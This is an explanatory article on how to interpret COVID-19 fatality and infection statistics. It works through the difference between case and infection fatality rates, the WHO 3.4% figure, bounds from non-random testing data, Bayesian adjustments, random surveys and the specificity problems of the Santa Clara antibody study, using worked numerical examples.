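# Confident claims about pandemic statistics and how to weigh them

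## Infections, recorded cases and fatality rates

A fatality rate is the share of people with a disease who die of it. When a new disease appears, governments, journalists and the public ask for this figure among the first, because it gives them a rough idea of how many deaths to expect if the disease spreads. Calculating it requires a count of deaths and a count of people who had the disease. Both counts are incomplete during an epidemic, and the count of people with the disease is usually the less complete. Many of the arguments over COVID-19, which spread around the world from early 2020, were fundamentally about the people missing from those counts.

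The *Glossary* of the CDC, the main public health agency of the United States, defines an infection as an invasion of the body by an infectious agent, whether or not the person falls ill. A case is an infection that the health system has recorded, because a test confirmed it or because a doctor suspected it from the patient's symptoms. Someone who catches the virus and stays at home with a sore throat for two days has an infection but is not counted as a case. Ascertainment is the share of infections, or of deaths, that the system records.

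Prevalence is the share of a population infected at a given time. It can fall, unlike the cumulative infection rate, which is the share that has been infected so far. Researchers often estimate the cumulative rate from seroprevalence, the share of people whose blood contains antibodies against the virus. The immune system makes these proteins in response to an infection, and they usually remain after it ends, so they are a sign of past infection.

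The case fatality rate (CFR) is deaths divided by recorded cases. A "crude" CFR divides deaths to date by cases to date, without allowing for patients who are still ill. The infection fatality rate (IFR) is deaths divided by all infections, recorded or not. It is the chance that an infected person will die, which is what most people want to know. The CDC glossary defines the case-fatality rate as the proportion of people "with a particular condition" who die of it, which could easily include people who never saw a doctor. It uses a separate term, the death-to-case ratio, for deaths divided by newly identified cases. Most public uses of "CFR" mean something closer to the death-to-case ratio.

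### One town, several fatality rates

An invented town of 100,000 people is three months into an epidemic. The virus has infected 10,000 of them, including 1,500 who are infected today. The town's clinics have recorded 2,000 cases and 60 deaths. The cumulative infection rate is therefore 10%, the prevalence is 1.5%, and the ascertainment rate, meaning the share of infections recorded as cases, is 20%. The 60 recorded deaths equal 3% of recorded cases, 0.6% of infections and 0.06% of the population.

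| The 60 recorded deaths divided by | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 recorded cases | 3% | crude CFR |
| 10,000 infections | 0.6% | IFR, if no deaths are missing |
| 100,000 residents | 0.06% | crude mortality rate |

The highest figure is fifty times the lowest. The CFR also depends on how widely the clinics test. If they had tested more people and recorded 4,000 cases, the crude CFR would be 1.5%, even with the same number of deaths.

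The death count is also incomplete. Suppose that another 20 people have died at home without a test, and that 20 of the recorded patients now in hospital will die in the coming weeks. The final CFR will be 80 deaths out of 2,000 recorded cases, or 4%, and the IFR will be 100 deaths out of 10,000 infections, or 1%. The crude CFR of 3% therefore underestimates the risk of death for recorded patients and is three times the risk for an infected person.

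Counting excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected without the epidemic, avoids some of these problems. If the town would normally bury 250 people in three months and has buried 330, the excess is 80, made up of the 60 recorded deaths and the 20 at home. In a real town the excess matches deaths from the disease less exactly, because an epidemic also kills people who cannot get other treatment and prevents some deaths, such as those on the roads, and because the expected number is an estimate. But the method does include deaths that nobody attributed to the disease. Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Uncertainty During a Pandemic*, point to reports that deaths in the first months of COVID-19 were far above the seasonal norm, particularly in places like New York. They add that some US states changed their rules during the pandemic for attributing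 a death to the virus, which raised the count in Michigan and lowered it in Colorado.

People confused these rates before COVID-19. Our World in Data's *Mortality Risk of COVID-19* (2020) gives the example of the 1918 influenza. By one estimate, it killed 50 million people, or 2.7% of the world's population at the time. Writers often repeat the 2.7% as a case fatality rate, but that would be correct only if everyone on Earth had caught the disease.

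### What the 3.4% figure measured

On 3 March 2020, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told the press in Geneva that about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases had died. *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (Ghebreyesus, 2020) gives totals of 90,893 reported cases and 3,110 deaths, so the arithmetic is right, and the word "reported" makes clear that this was a crude case fatality rate (CFR). He then said that, by comparison, seasonal flu generally kills far fewer than 1% of "those infected". This compared deaths among recorded cases of COVID-19 with deaths among all flu infections, and listeners had little reason to notice the difference.

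The qualifier soon disappeared from headlines. KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*, a press digest from a US health policy organisation, omits it from the title and quotes a CNBC headline announcing a global "death rate" of 3.4%. Reading such a figure as the risk of death after infection leads to alarming totals. *Answering the initial 20 questions on COVID-19 (January-February 2020)* works through an example using the 2% figure current a few weeks earlier, in which nobody is immune, so everyone catches the virus and 2% of 7.5 billion people, or 150 million, die. This calculation treats a case fatality rate (CFR) as an infection fatality rate (IFR) and assumes a cumulative infection rate of 100%.

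The mistake was understandable. Ghebreyesus also reported that only 1% of recorded cases in China had no symptoms. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* notes, in describing those early data, that the CFR and the IFR would be about the same if symptomless infections were really so uncommon. Bruce Aylward, who had led a WHO mission to China, told the *New York Times* that he saw no evidence of a large hidden mass of infections, though he allowed that antibody tests might change his mind. But the 1% came from recorded cases, and people who feel well seldom ask for a test, so the figure is a poor guide to how common symptomless infections were. Ghebreyesus himself said that only antibody studies in large numbers of people could settle the matter.

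Epidemiologists immediately objected that the figure could be too high or too low. Missed infections make the denominator too small and push a crude CFR above the IFR, while missed deaths and deaths still to come among people already ill make the numerator too small and push it down. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General’s comments*, a set of responses gathered for British journalists, John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine explained that patients who died did so two to three weeks or more after falling ill. Deaths should therefore be divided by the number of cases a few weeks earlier, which is much smaller in a fast-growing epidemic. He thought that dividing reported deaths by reported cases would almost certainly give the wrong answer unless the two biases cancelled out. Christl Donnelly of Oxford and Imperial College London expected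 the 3.4% to rise further if doctors went on diagnosing the same mix of patients, but also put the IFR at 1%. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Mark Woolhouse of Edinburgh mentioned disputed studies suggesting that 3.4% was about ten times too high.

A country's CFR can change a lot during an outbreak. According to Our World in Data, China's was 17.3% in the earliest stage and 0.7% among patients who fell ill after 1 February. Better testing and treatment explain part of the fall. Some of it is probably due to the delay between illness and death, because the data end on 20 February, when many of the later patients had only recently fallen ill.

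In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari read the 3.4% more carefully, as an upper bound on the share of infected people who had died by 3 March, provided that the count of deaths was accurate. Unrecorded deaths could lift the true share above 3.4%, and the bound does not cover people who were ill on 3 March and died later.

WHO published the missing qualification three days after the briefing. Its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) gave the ratio of reported deaths to reported cases as 3–4% and added that the rate among infections "will be lower". The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, adapted the same questions and answers on 25 March in *Similarities and differences* (2020), which kept the 3–4% figure but left out the clause about infections. According to the news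 site Health Policy Watch, WHO did not give an official estimate of the IFR until August, when it put the range at 0.6% to 1%. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020), a technical brief from the same month, reported that estimates were converging on roughly 0.5–1%, while crude CFRs by country ranged from under 0.1% to over 25%.

For COVID-19, the crude fatality rate overstated the risk of dying after infection, because missed infections had a larger effect on it than deaths that were unrecorded or had yet to occur. A crude rate can also be too low. Early reports on the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda gave a fatality rate of around 10%. Geddes (2026), in *Just how deadly is Ebola?*, compares that with 32% and 36% in the two earlier outbreaks of the same species, the Bundibugyo virus, and warns that unrecorded deaths and patients who are still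 ill can make such a figure too low. Statistical methods exist to correct for delayed deaths, but they need data on individual patients that are rarely available in time during an outbreak.

### Chance, systematic error and assumptions

Calculating an IFR from recorded cases requires an estimate of the number of infections, which can be wrong for reasons largely unrelated to each other.

Chance is the most familiar source of error. If researchers test a random 1,000 residents of the invented town, they should find about 100 who have had the virus, but by chance they might find 90 or 115. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range built so that it has a stated probability, usually 95%, of including the true value. For 100 positives in 1,000, the interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%, and a larger sample would narrow it.

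Systematic error comes from who gets tested or counted and from the test itself, and a bigger sample does not remove it. Suppose the researchers advertise for volunteers instead, and people who have had the virus are twice as likely to come forward. About 18% of the volunteers will then have had it, against 10% of the town. With 10,000 volunteers, the usual formula gives an interval of roughly 17.4% to 18.9%, which is narrow but far from the true 10%. In the United States in 2021, two online surveys with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week overestimated how many adults had received a first vaccine dose, even though their margins of error were very small. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) could establish the error because the CDC had its own count of vaccinations, but there is seldom such a count for infections.

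Tests also introduce errors. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive when the person has what it is designed to detect, and specificity is the probability that it is negative when the person does not. Imperfect specificity distorts estimates most when few people have been infected. If 1% have been infected, a test with 98% specificity will give false positives for about 20 people in every 1,000, twice the number who have had the virus. A formula can correct for this, but its accuracy depends on how well the test's error rates are known.

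Estimates also depend on the assumptions built into a model. Early in 2020, several groups used the growth of reported cases in Wuhan to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect. Zelner and colleagues observe that some of these groups implicitly assumed that the share of infections being recorded was constant. If clinics were finding a larger share each week, recorded cases would have grown faster than infections, and the estimate would have been too high. Other groups instead used cases found among travellers, which meant assuming that travellers resembled everyone else. Zelner and colleagues treat the spread between such estimates as itself a measure of uncertainty, and warn that modellers who leave out any source of uncertainty will be overconfident.

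The interval printed beside an estimate usually reflects only random sampling error. In *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, Gustafson and McCandless (2010) describe this as normal practice in their field, with selection bias and measurement error mentioned only briefly under "study limitations". They review methods for widening an interval to include systematic error, which require stating how large that error might be. *How much trachomatous trichiasis is there?*, a guide to surveys of an eye disease, states that biases cannot be quantified at all, which seems too pessimistic given these methods. A 95% interval around an epidemic figure therefore does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

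### Wrong claims and unsupported claims

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose she gives a range for next month's deaths in each of 20 towns, with 90% confidence in each range. If she is well calibrated, about 18 of the ranges will contain the actual number of deaths. If only 11 do, her ranges were too narrow and she was overconfident. One miss shows very little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster misses on about one in ten of her 90% ranges.

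A claim can therefore be wrong without being overconfident, and an overconfident claim can turn out to be right. Suppose an official in the invented town knows only of the 2,000 cases and 60 deaths and announces that the IFR is 1%. He is right by luck. Infections could number anything from 2,000 to 100,000, so even if no deaths were missing or pending, his data would fit any IFR from 0.06% to 3%. Manski and Molinari criticize the single-number estimates of early 2020 on similar grounds. They call it misguided to publish a figure that rests on poorly justified assumptions, whether or not it later proves close.

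The argument over the 3.4% contains examples of both faults. On 4 March President Donald Trump told Fox News that it was "really a false number" and that the true rate was "way under 1%". The number was correct as the share of reported cases that had died. Trump expected a lower rate because people with mild illness never see a doctor, which was sound reasoning that several experts shared. But he called his figure a hunch, and nobody then had the data to justify "way under". Ghebreyesus went beyond his evidence on a different point. He said that COVID-19 spread less efficiently than flu "from the data we have so far", then repeated the claim in his summary without those words. Three days later WHO's situation report put the number of people infected by each COVID-19 patient above the number for flu, so by that measure his claim was also wrong.

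Critics of official figures also made mistakes. In *Public Health Lessons Learned From Biases in Coronavirus Mortality Overestimation*, Brown (2020) disputed testimony to the US Congress on 11 March that the coronavirus was ten times as lethal as seasonal flu. Brown argued that officials had compared a CFR for the coronavirus with an IFR for flu, which is a sound thing to warn against in general. But by Brown's own account, the testimony had already lowered the coronavirus figure from 2–3% to 1% to allow for infections with mild symptoms or none, which makes it a rough IFR and the comparison fair. Brown also took the US total of 80,000 deaths by 9 May as evidence that the estimate had been inflated, but this compared deaths partway through an epidemic with the toll of a whole flu season.

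## What can be inferred when most people were never tested

The official in the invented town announced an IFR of 1% knowing only the recorded cases and deaths. He would have learned more by asking the clinics how many people had tested negative. Suppose the clinics tested 8,000 of the town's 100,000 residents and found 2,000 positive, and assume for now that every result was right. Then 8% of residents have been tested, and 25% of them were infected.

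Every resident is either tested or untested, so the infection rate for the whole town is the average of the rates in those two groups, weighted by their sizes:

infection rate = (rate among the tested × share tested) + (rate among the untested × share untested)

infection rate = (25% × 0.08) + (rate among the untested × 0.92)

The tested residents contribute 2 percentage points to the town's infection rate. The clinics have no information about the rate among untested residents, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. If none of the untested have had the virus, the town's infection rate is 2%, and if all of them have, it is 94%. These are the bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The true rate of 10% lies between them, but they rule out very few other rates.

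The bounds are 92 percentage points apart, which is the share of residents who were not tested. Doubling the number of tests would still leave a gap of 84 points. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem. Like other systematic errors, it cannot be eliminated by collecting more observations of the same kind. Economists say that a quantity is "partially identified" when data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

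Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the untested. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most places tested mainly people with symptoms or a known contact, so it was reasonable to assume that tested people were at least as likely to have had the virus as untested people. In the invented town, the infection rate among the untested can then be no higher than 25%, so the rate for the whole town is between 2% and 25%. If no deaths are missing or pending, the town's 60 deaths imply an IFR between 0.24% and 3%. From the official's two numbers alone, it could have been as low as 0.06%.

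This assumption is about groups, not individuals. Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, point out that some people at high risk may avoid a test out of fear, but that the assumption still holds as long as they do not outweigh those who seek a test because they feel ill. It could fail where testing carries a stigma, or where most tests go to a low-risk group such as routinely screened office staff.

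### Illinois, New York and Italy in April 2020

Manski and Molinari applied this reasoning to official data from two US states and Italy. The table gives the figures for 6 April 2020 and the resulting bounds on the cumulative infection rate.

| | Illinois | New York | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population tested | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Share of tests positive | 19.5% | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Bounds with no assumption about the untested | 0.1–99.6% | 0.7–99.0% | 0.2–99.0% |
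| Bounds if tested people are at least as likely to be infected | 0.1–19.5% | 0.7–40.8% | 0.2–18.4% |
| The same, allowing for test error | 0.1–51.7% | 0.8–64.5% | 0.3–51.0% |

With no assumption about the untested, the data ruled out almost nothing. The assumption about who got tested lowered the upper bound to the share of tests that were positive, but allowing for test error raised it again by a large amount.

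Manski and Molinari took every positive result as correct but assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had been infected. In New York, 59.2% of tests were negative. If 40% of those were wrong, another 23.7% of tested people had been infected, for a total of 64.5%, and the rate among the untested could be just as high. For the lower bound, they assumed that 10% of negatives were wrong and that no untested person had been infected. They based the 10–40% range on thin evidence: a conversation with one infectious disease specialist, press reports, and a study of rapid flu tests in which about 15% of negatives were wrong.

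Dividing deaths by infections turns these bounds into bounds on the IFR, with the highest infection rate giving the lowest fatality rate. For Italy on 6 April, the IFR bounds were 0.1% and 8.6%. This range is wide, but it excludes the crude CFR of 12.5% that a reader would have calculated from that day's official totals. The exclusion depends on the assumption that at least 10% of negative results were wrong. Without it, every infection in Italy could have been a recorded case, and the range would have included 12.5%.

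More testing of the same kind hardly helped. Manski and Molinari report that by 24 April the share of people tested had roughly tripled in Illinois, to 1.5%, and had reached 4% in New York and 2.7% in Italy. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) gives the bounds for that date.

| 24 April 2020 | Cumulative infection rate | IFR |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.4–52.5% | 0–3.3% |
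| New York | 1.7–61.8% | 0.1–4.9% |
| Italy | 0.6–47.1% | 0.1–7.7% |

The later data narrowed the earlier ranges a little. A cumulative infection rate cannot fall, so an upper bound of about 47% for Italy in late April also applies to every earlier date.

Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow. The official figures counted tests, and some people had more than one, so fewer people were tested than the figures suggest. The fatality bounds also rely on the official count of deaths. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Modi, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths in Italian towns with those of previous years and estimated that COVID-19 had killed 59,000 to 62,000 people by 9 September 2020, against an official count of 36,000. With that many deaths missing, the true IFR could be above the stated upper bound. Missing deaths do not invalidate the lower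 bound, because adding them can only raise the rate.

### Ruling out a flu-like fatality rate

In spring 2020 some commentators suggested that COVID-19 was about as deadly as seasonal flu, with an IFR near 0.1%, and that a vast number of mild infections had gone unnoticed. Manski and Molinari's bounds could barely rule this out. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, calculates that their assumptions gave a minimum IFR of 0.10% for Italy on 24 April.

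Stoye thought the problem was how they had described test error. The share of negative results that are wrong depends partly on the test and partly on how many of the people tested are infected. If a clinic tests 1,000 people and none of them has the virus, no negative result can be wrong, however bad the test. An assumption about wrong negatives is therefore also an assumption about infections. If up to 40% of negatives may be wrong, the upper bound on the infection rate is at least 40%, even if every test comes back negative. The assumption also implied a remarkably poor test, one that in Illinois on 16 March would have detected only 20% to 50% of infections among the people tested.

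Stoye instead assumed that the test's sensitivity was between 70% and 95%, a range that Cornell University used to plan its autumn 2020 reopening and that had support in the medical literature of the time. If 18.4% of tested Italians were positive and the test found at least 70% of infections, then at most 18.4 ÷ 0.7, or 26.3%, of the people tested had had the virus. He kept the assumption that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, so 26.3% is also the upper bound for Italy as a whole on 6 April, about half of Manski and Molinari's 51.0%.

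By 24 April, at most 16.9% of people in Italy had been infected, so the infection fatality rate (IFR) there was at least 0.26%. This minimum had passed 0.1%, the flu-like level, on 29 March. On 24 April the minimum was 0.16% in New York but only 0.05% in Illinois, so data from Illinois alone could not have settled whether the IFR was above the flu-like level.

The Italian result does not depend much on the choice of 70%. For the IFR to have been 0.1%, about 44% of Italians would have had to catch the virus by 24 April, and the test would have had to miss nearly three in four of the infected people who took it. Unrecorded deaths make a flu-like rate even harder to defend. Manski is cautious about sensitivity figures in general because researchers measure them in special groups of patients whose true status they know, then assume that they hold for everyone else. Stoye also published in January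 2021, when it was easier to see which assumptions were worth trying. But the testing data and the sensitivity range were both available in April 2020, and together they were enough to show that the flu comparison was wrong for Italy, even though his bounds still placed the infection rate anywhere between 0.3% and 16.9%.

### Stronger assumptions and narrower answers

So far, the only assumption about who got tested concerns direction: infected people were at least as likely to get a test as anyone else. Stoye also shows what happens if they were more likely by some minimum factor. He expresses the factor as an odds ratio, k, meaning that the odds of having had a test are at least k times as high for infected people as for the rest. If y is the share of tests that are positive, t the share of people tested and s the lowest plausible sensitivity, then

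highest infection rate = (y ÷ s) × [s + (k − 1) × t × (s − y)] ÷ [k × (s − y) + y]

When k is 1, this reduces to y ÷ s, the figure used for Italy above. A larger k lowers the maximum infection rate, because if testing is good at finding infected people, fewer of them can remain among the untested. For Italy on 24 April, a k of at least 2 lowers the maximum infection rate from 16.9% to 9.4% and raises the minimum IFR from 0.26% to 0.46%. The minimum IFR is 0.65% if k is at least 3 and 1.02% if k is at least 5.

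These numbers are much more useful if the assumption is right, but they can mislead if it is wrong. In the invented town, clinics have found 2,000 of the 10,000 infected residents and tested 6,000 of the 90,000 others, so the true odds ratio is 3.5. An analyst who assumes that k is at least 2 gets an upper bound of about 15%, which is correct and tighter than 25%. An analyst who assumes that k is at least 5 gets a narrower range, 2% to 7.8%, but it excludes the true rate of 10%. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the clinics' records.

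Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility," meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The law gives no way to measure credibility, so two careful people can still disagree about whether a k of 2 is reasonable.

Many estimates in 2020 relied on assumptions strong enough to give a single number. NBER's *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* (2020), a digest from a US economic research organisation, describes a method developed by Ali Hortaçsu, Jiarui Liu and Timothy Schwieg. They assumed that travellers leaving an epidemic's starting point were equally likely to be infected wherever they were going, and that infected travellers passed on the virus at the same rate in 20 US counties as in Iceland, which had tested people at random. They concluded that tests had confirmed only 4% of US infections by 13 March.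 The implied infection fatality rate had a median of 0.27% across the counties and ranged from 0.02% in Honolulu to 1.81% in Wayne County, Michigan. A ninetyfold spread is hard to explain by differences between the populations, and the economists warned that their results were very sensitive to their assumptions.

Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, looked at how the share of positive tests changed as US states tested more people, and extended that pattern to the whole population. They estimated 12 infections for every identified case in the first wave. Their method assumes that the pattern holds at testing levels far higher than any state had reached. In its favour, they report that the results agree with antibody surveys and excess deaths. This check was hardly possible in the first weeks of the pandemic.

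Campbell, de Valpine and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adjustment for Preferential Testing in Estimating Infection Fatality Rates*, use "preferential testing" to mean the tendency of infected people to get tested more often than others. For each European country, they observed deaths as a share of the population and positives as a share of tests. Those two quantities cannot determine the three unknowns, which are the infection rate, the infection fatality rate and the strength of preferential testing. A Bayesian analysis deals with this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data.

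The prior for preferential testing was loose. It assumed that infected people were typically about six times as likely as others to get a test, with a one-in-four chance that the figure was below 2.7 and the same chance that it was above 14.3. The prior for the IFR was much tighter and assumed that the rate differed little between countries. If the IFR is almost the same everywhere, a country with many positive tests but few deaths has probably targeted its tests more closely, so the differences between countries help to estimate the bias in each.

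Campbell and colleagues combined official statistics from 26 countries with five antibody surveys that they treated as representative. They estimated an infection fatality rate (IFR) for Europe of 0.53% (95% interval 0.39% to 0.69%). The five surveys alone gave 0.54% (0.41% to 0.68%), so adding the official statistics barely changed the overall estimate, though it allowed them to estimate IFRs for individual countries. In simulations with a true IFR of 2%, the model without any representative samples gave average estimates far above or far below 2%, depending on the priors and the strength of preferential testing. When they let the IFR vary more between the five surveys, the interval widened to 0.37% to 0.80% using the same data.

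An interval of 0.39–0.69% shows where the IFR probably lies for someone who accepts the priors, whereas Stoye's much wider bounds cover every value that the assumptions permit, without ranking them. Few epidemiologists in April 2020 would have thought an infection rate of 47% in Italy as likely as one of 5%, and the Bayesian approach has the advantage that a prior can include that judgement. A prior can also include a mistaken judgement, which is why Campbell and colleagues' simulations are as valuable as their estimate. Their result depends most heavily on the five surveys, which came from places that the virus had hit hard. The researchers who ran these surveys had described them as representative, although one, in Croatia, covered industrial workers.

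### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Long before COVID-19, statisticians complained that worst-case error calculations gave values too large to be useful. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed in 1954 to calculate the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey. In 1977 Cochran played the idea down because the resulting values were too large.

Manski and Molinari's range for Italy's IFR on 24 April ran from 0.1%, roughly that of flu, to 7.7%, about one death for every 13 infections. A range that wide would be little help to a minister deciding whether to close schools. But if she picks 1% from inside it, she knows no more than she did before, and her staff may soon forget that the figure was her choice. A range that is useless for one purpose can still be useful for another. Italian hospitals could not have used Stoye's bounds to predict how many patients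 to expect, but the bounds were enough to reject the flu comparison.

Manski replies that people can make reasonable decisions from a range alone. He favours minimax regret, a rule in which the decision-maker works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest worst-case gap. Suppose the invented town will need between 20 and 100 extra hospital beds next month. Each unused bed wastes $1,000, and the council values the harm from each missing bed at $3,000. If it orders 80 beds, the most it can lose is $60,000, either by leaving 60 beds empty or by being 20 short. If it orders 60, the midpoint, it could be 40 beds short and lose $120,000. The council can use this rule without guessing the most likely number of patients, though it must put a dollar value on harm.

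This is a good answer in principle, though in August 2020 Manski knew of no cost-benefit analysis of COVID-19 policy that had used such a rule. It also works less well as the range grows. With bounds of 0 and 10,000 beds, the council would order 7,500 by the same calculation, which no town could pay for.

When the range of possible values is wide, it is often better to find data with fewer missing test results. Manski and Molinari mention a hospital that tested every woman who came to give birth and found 33 infections among 215. Sacks and colleagues built a method on this idea using 2020 records from Indiana. Hospitals there tested roughly 25–40% of patients admitted for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, such as childbirth, appendicitis and road accidents, while no more than about 3% of the general population was tested in any week.

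Sacks and colleagues estimated weekly prevalence rather than the cumulative rate. For the week of 12 June, statewide testing data and the assumption about who got tested gave bounds of 0.05% and 4.5%. They then assumed that these hospital patients were at least as likely to be infected as other residents, which lowered the upper bound to 2.2%. Assuming the patients were exactly as likely to be infected raised the lower bound to 0.7%. On average, the "at least as likely" assumption cut the width of the range by about half.

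Those ranges were narrow enough to show that infections had risen, provided the patients had the same infection risk as everyone else. Under that assumption, prevalence was at most 1.6% in the week of 18 September and higher than that in every week after 30 October, so the rise could not be due to more testing. The assumption is open to question because the upper bounds for different types of patient ranged from 2.1% to 8.7%, although the groups were small and their margins of error overlapped. Sacks and colleagues also found that estimates from a survey of randomly chosen Indiana residents fell within the bounds that did not require equal risk.

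### What a random sample adds

If researchers test people at random, the infection rate among the tested should equal the rate among the untested, apart from chance. The unknown term in the town's equation can then be estimated, and a few thousand tests can be more informative than millions of tests on people with symptoms. Manski and Molinari end their paper by urging random testing. In Campbell and colleagues' simulations, adding eight representative samples to twelve biased ones made the intervals for the IFR much narrower.

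Random sampling does not remove test error. Suppose 5% of a very large random sample tests positive, with no false positives. If the test's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%, the true rate is between 5.3% and 7.1%. Manski and Molinari's assumption about negative results would give 14.5% to 43% for the same survey, which is hardly believable. They chose that assumption for people with symptoms or known contacts, among whom false negatives are common, and it does not apply to a sample of mostly healthy people.

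Non-response is harder to handle. From 25 to 29 April 2020, Indiana ran a statewide survey of current infection among people aged 12 and over, drawing a separate random sample from each of the state's ten public health districts. According to *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020), the organisers contacted 15,495 people, of whom 3,658 (24%) were in the final sample.

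The infection status of the other 76% is unknown, as it was for the untested residents of the invented town. If 2% of participants in such a survey tested positive, the bounds on prevalence with no assumptions about non-participants would be 0.5% and 77%. In practice, researchers assume that non-participants were much like participants, perhaps after adjusting for age or sex. Manski doubts that this is often credible. But a milder assumption still gives a usable answer. If non-participants were between half and twice as likely to be infected as participants, prevalence would be between 1.2% and 3.5%. Limits like these are easier to defend for a random survey than for clinic data, because illness is the main reason people go to a clinic but only one of many reasons they accept or refuse a survey invitation.

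Campbell and colleagues note that studies in Iceland and in Santa Clara County, California, had trouble recruiting, and that such surveys tend to attract people who worry they were exposed and to miss those who are isolating or in hospital. These tendencies push the estimated infection rate in opposite directions, so it is not obvious whether it will be too high or too low.

In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, Irons and Raftery (2021) call random surveys the only source that is even meant to be unbiased, but add that they cover few places and dates and that their results arrive late. Irons and Raftery used surveys from Indiana and Ohio to work out how recorded cases related to infections, and then estimated daily infections in every US state. This makes good use of scarce data, but it assumes that the relationship found in two Midwestern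 states can guide estimates for the rest.

Even with a good estimate of infections, the IFR depends on how deaths are counted. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis that used Spain's nationwide 2020 antibody survey to estimate the IFR among people living outside institutions. With the same survey, the estimate was 0.8% using confirmed COVID-19 deaths and 1.1% using excess deaths.

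## Antibody surveys and the dispute over how deadly COVID-19 was

Antibody surveys can find infections that no clinic recorded, so researchers can use them to estimate the infection fatality rate (IFR) without relying on case counts. In April 2020, the first such survey reported from the United States gave an IFR of 0.12% to 0.2%, not far above the 0.1% often quoted for seasonal flu. Estimates from places with large outbreaks had been 0.5% to 1%. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the test gave false positives for one or three in every 200 uninfected people.

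### The Santa Clara County study

On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford-based team that included Eran Bendavid, Jay Bhattacharya and John Ioannidis tested 2,718 adults and 612 children living in Santa Clara County, California. Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a critical summary of the study's first version, describes how the team recruited volunteers through targeted Facebook advertisements. People registered online and drove to a test site, and each adult could bring one child from the same household. A rapid blood test found antibodies in 50 of the 3,330 participants, or 1.5%.

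The volunteers did not match the county's population, so the team gave more weight to participants of under-represented sexes, races and zip codes. This raised the estimate from 1.5% to 2.81%. The team then corrected for test error, which gave 2.49% using the manufacturer's accuracy data and 4.16% using results from their own laboratory. From those two figures, they estimated 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 for each of the county's 956 confirmed cases on 1 April. Assuming about 100 deaths in the county, including some that had yet to occur, they calculated an IFR of 0.12% to 0.2%.

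These adjustments accounted for most of the difference between the raw result and the headline. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, points out in CHANCE's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* that 1.5% of the county is 29,000 people. That is already about 30 times the number of confirmed cases, but well short of 50 to 85 times.

The upper figure of 4.16% had especially weak support. The Stanford laboratory had tested 37 samples known to contain antibodies and detected them in 25, a sensitivity of 67.6%. It had also tested 30 samples known to contain none, and all came back negative. The team took this as a specificity of 100%, so they treated every positive in the survey as real and divided 2.81% by 0.676 to allow for missed infections. But a test that wrongly flags 5% of uninfected people would give 30 correct negatives out of 30 about one time in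 five.

### False positives where few people are infected

The positives in a survey are a mixture of infected people whom the test detects and uninfected people whom it wrongly flags:

share positive = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Here "prevalence" means the share of people with antibodies. Solving for it gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

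If 1.5% of tests are positive, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 99.5%, the numerator is 0.015 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.010, and the denominator is 0.795, so the estimate is about 1.3%. If the specificity is 98.5% instead, the numerator and the estimate are both zero. The table shows the formula's estimates for the Santa Clara result before any reweighting.

| Specificity | False positives expected among 3,330 uninfected people | Estimated share with antibodies |
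|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.9% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.0% | 67 | −0.6% |

A share can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is too low or that the sample happened by chance to have fewer false positives than expected. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 1.4% to 1.1%.

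Uncertainty about a test's specificity matters much less where infection is common. If 15% of a sample tests positive, a specificity of 99.5% gives an estimated infection rate of 18.2%, and a specificity of 98.5% gives 17.2%. Santa Clara County was a difficult place to run an antibody survey because so few people there had been infected.

The first version of the study had little evidence for choosing between the rows of the table. The manufacturer and the Stanford laboratory had tested 401 known negative samples between them and found two false positives, a rate of 0.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 1.79% for that rate. The interval includes 1.5%, the rate at which every positive in the survey could have been false.

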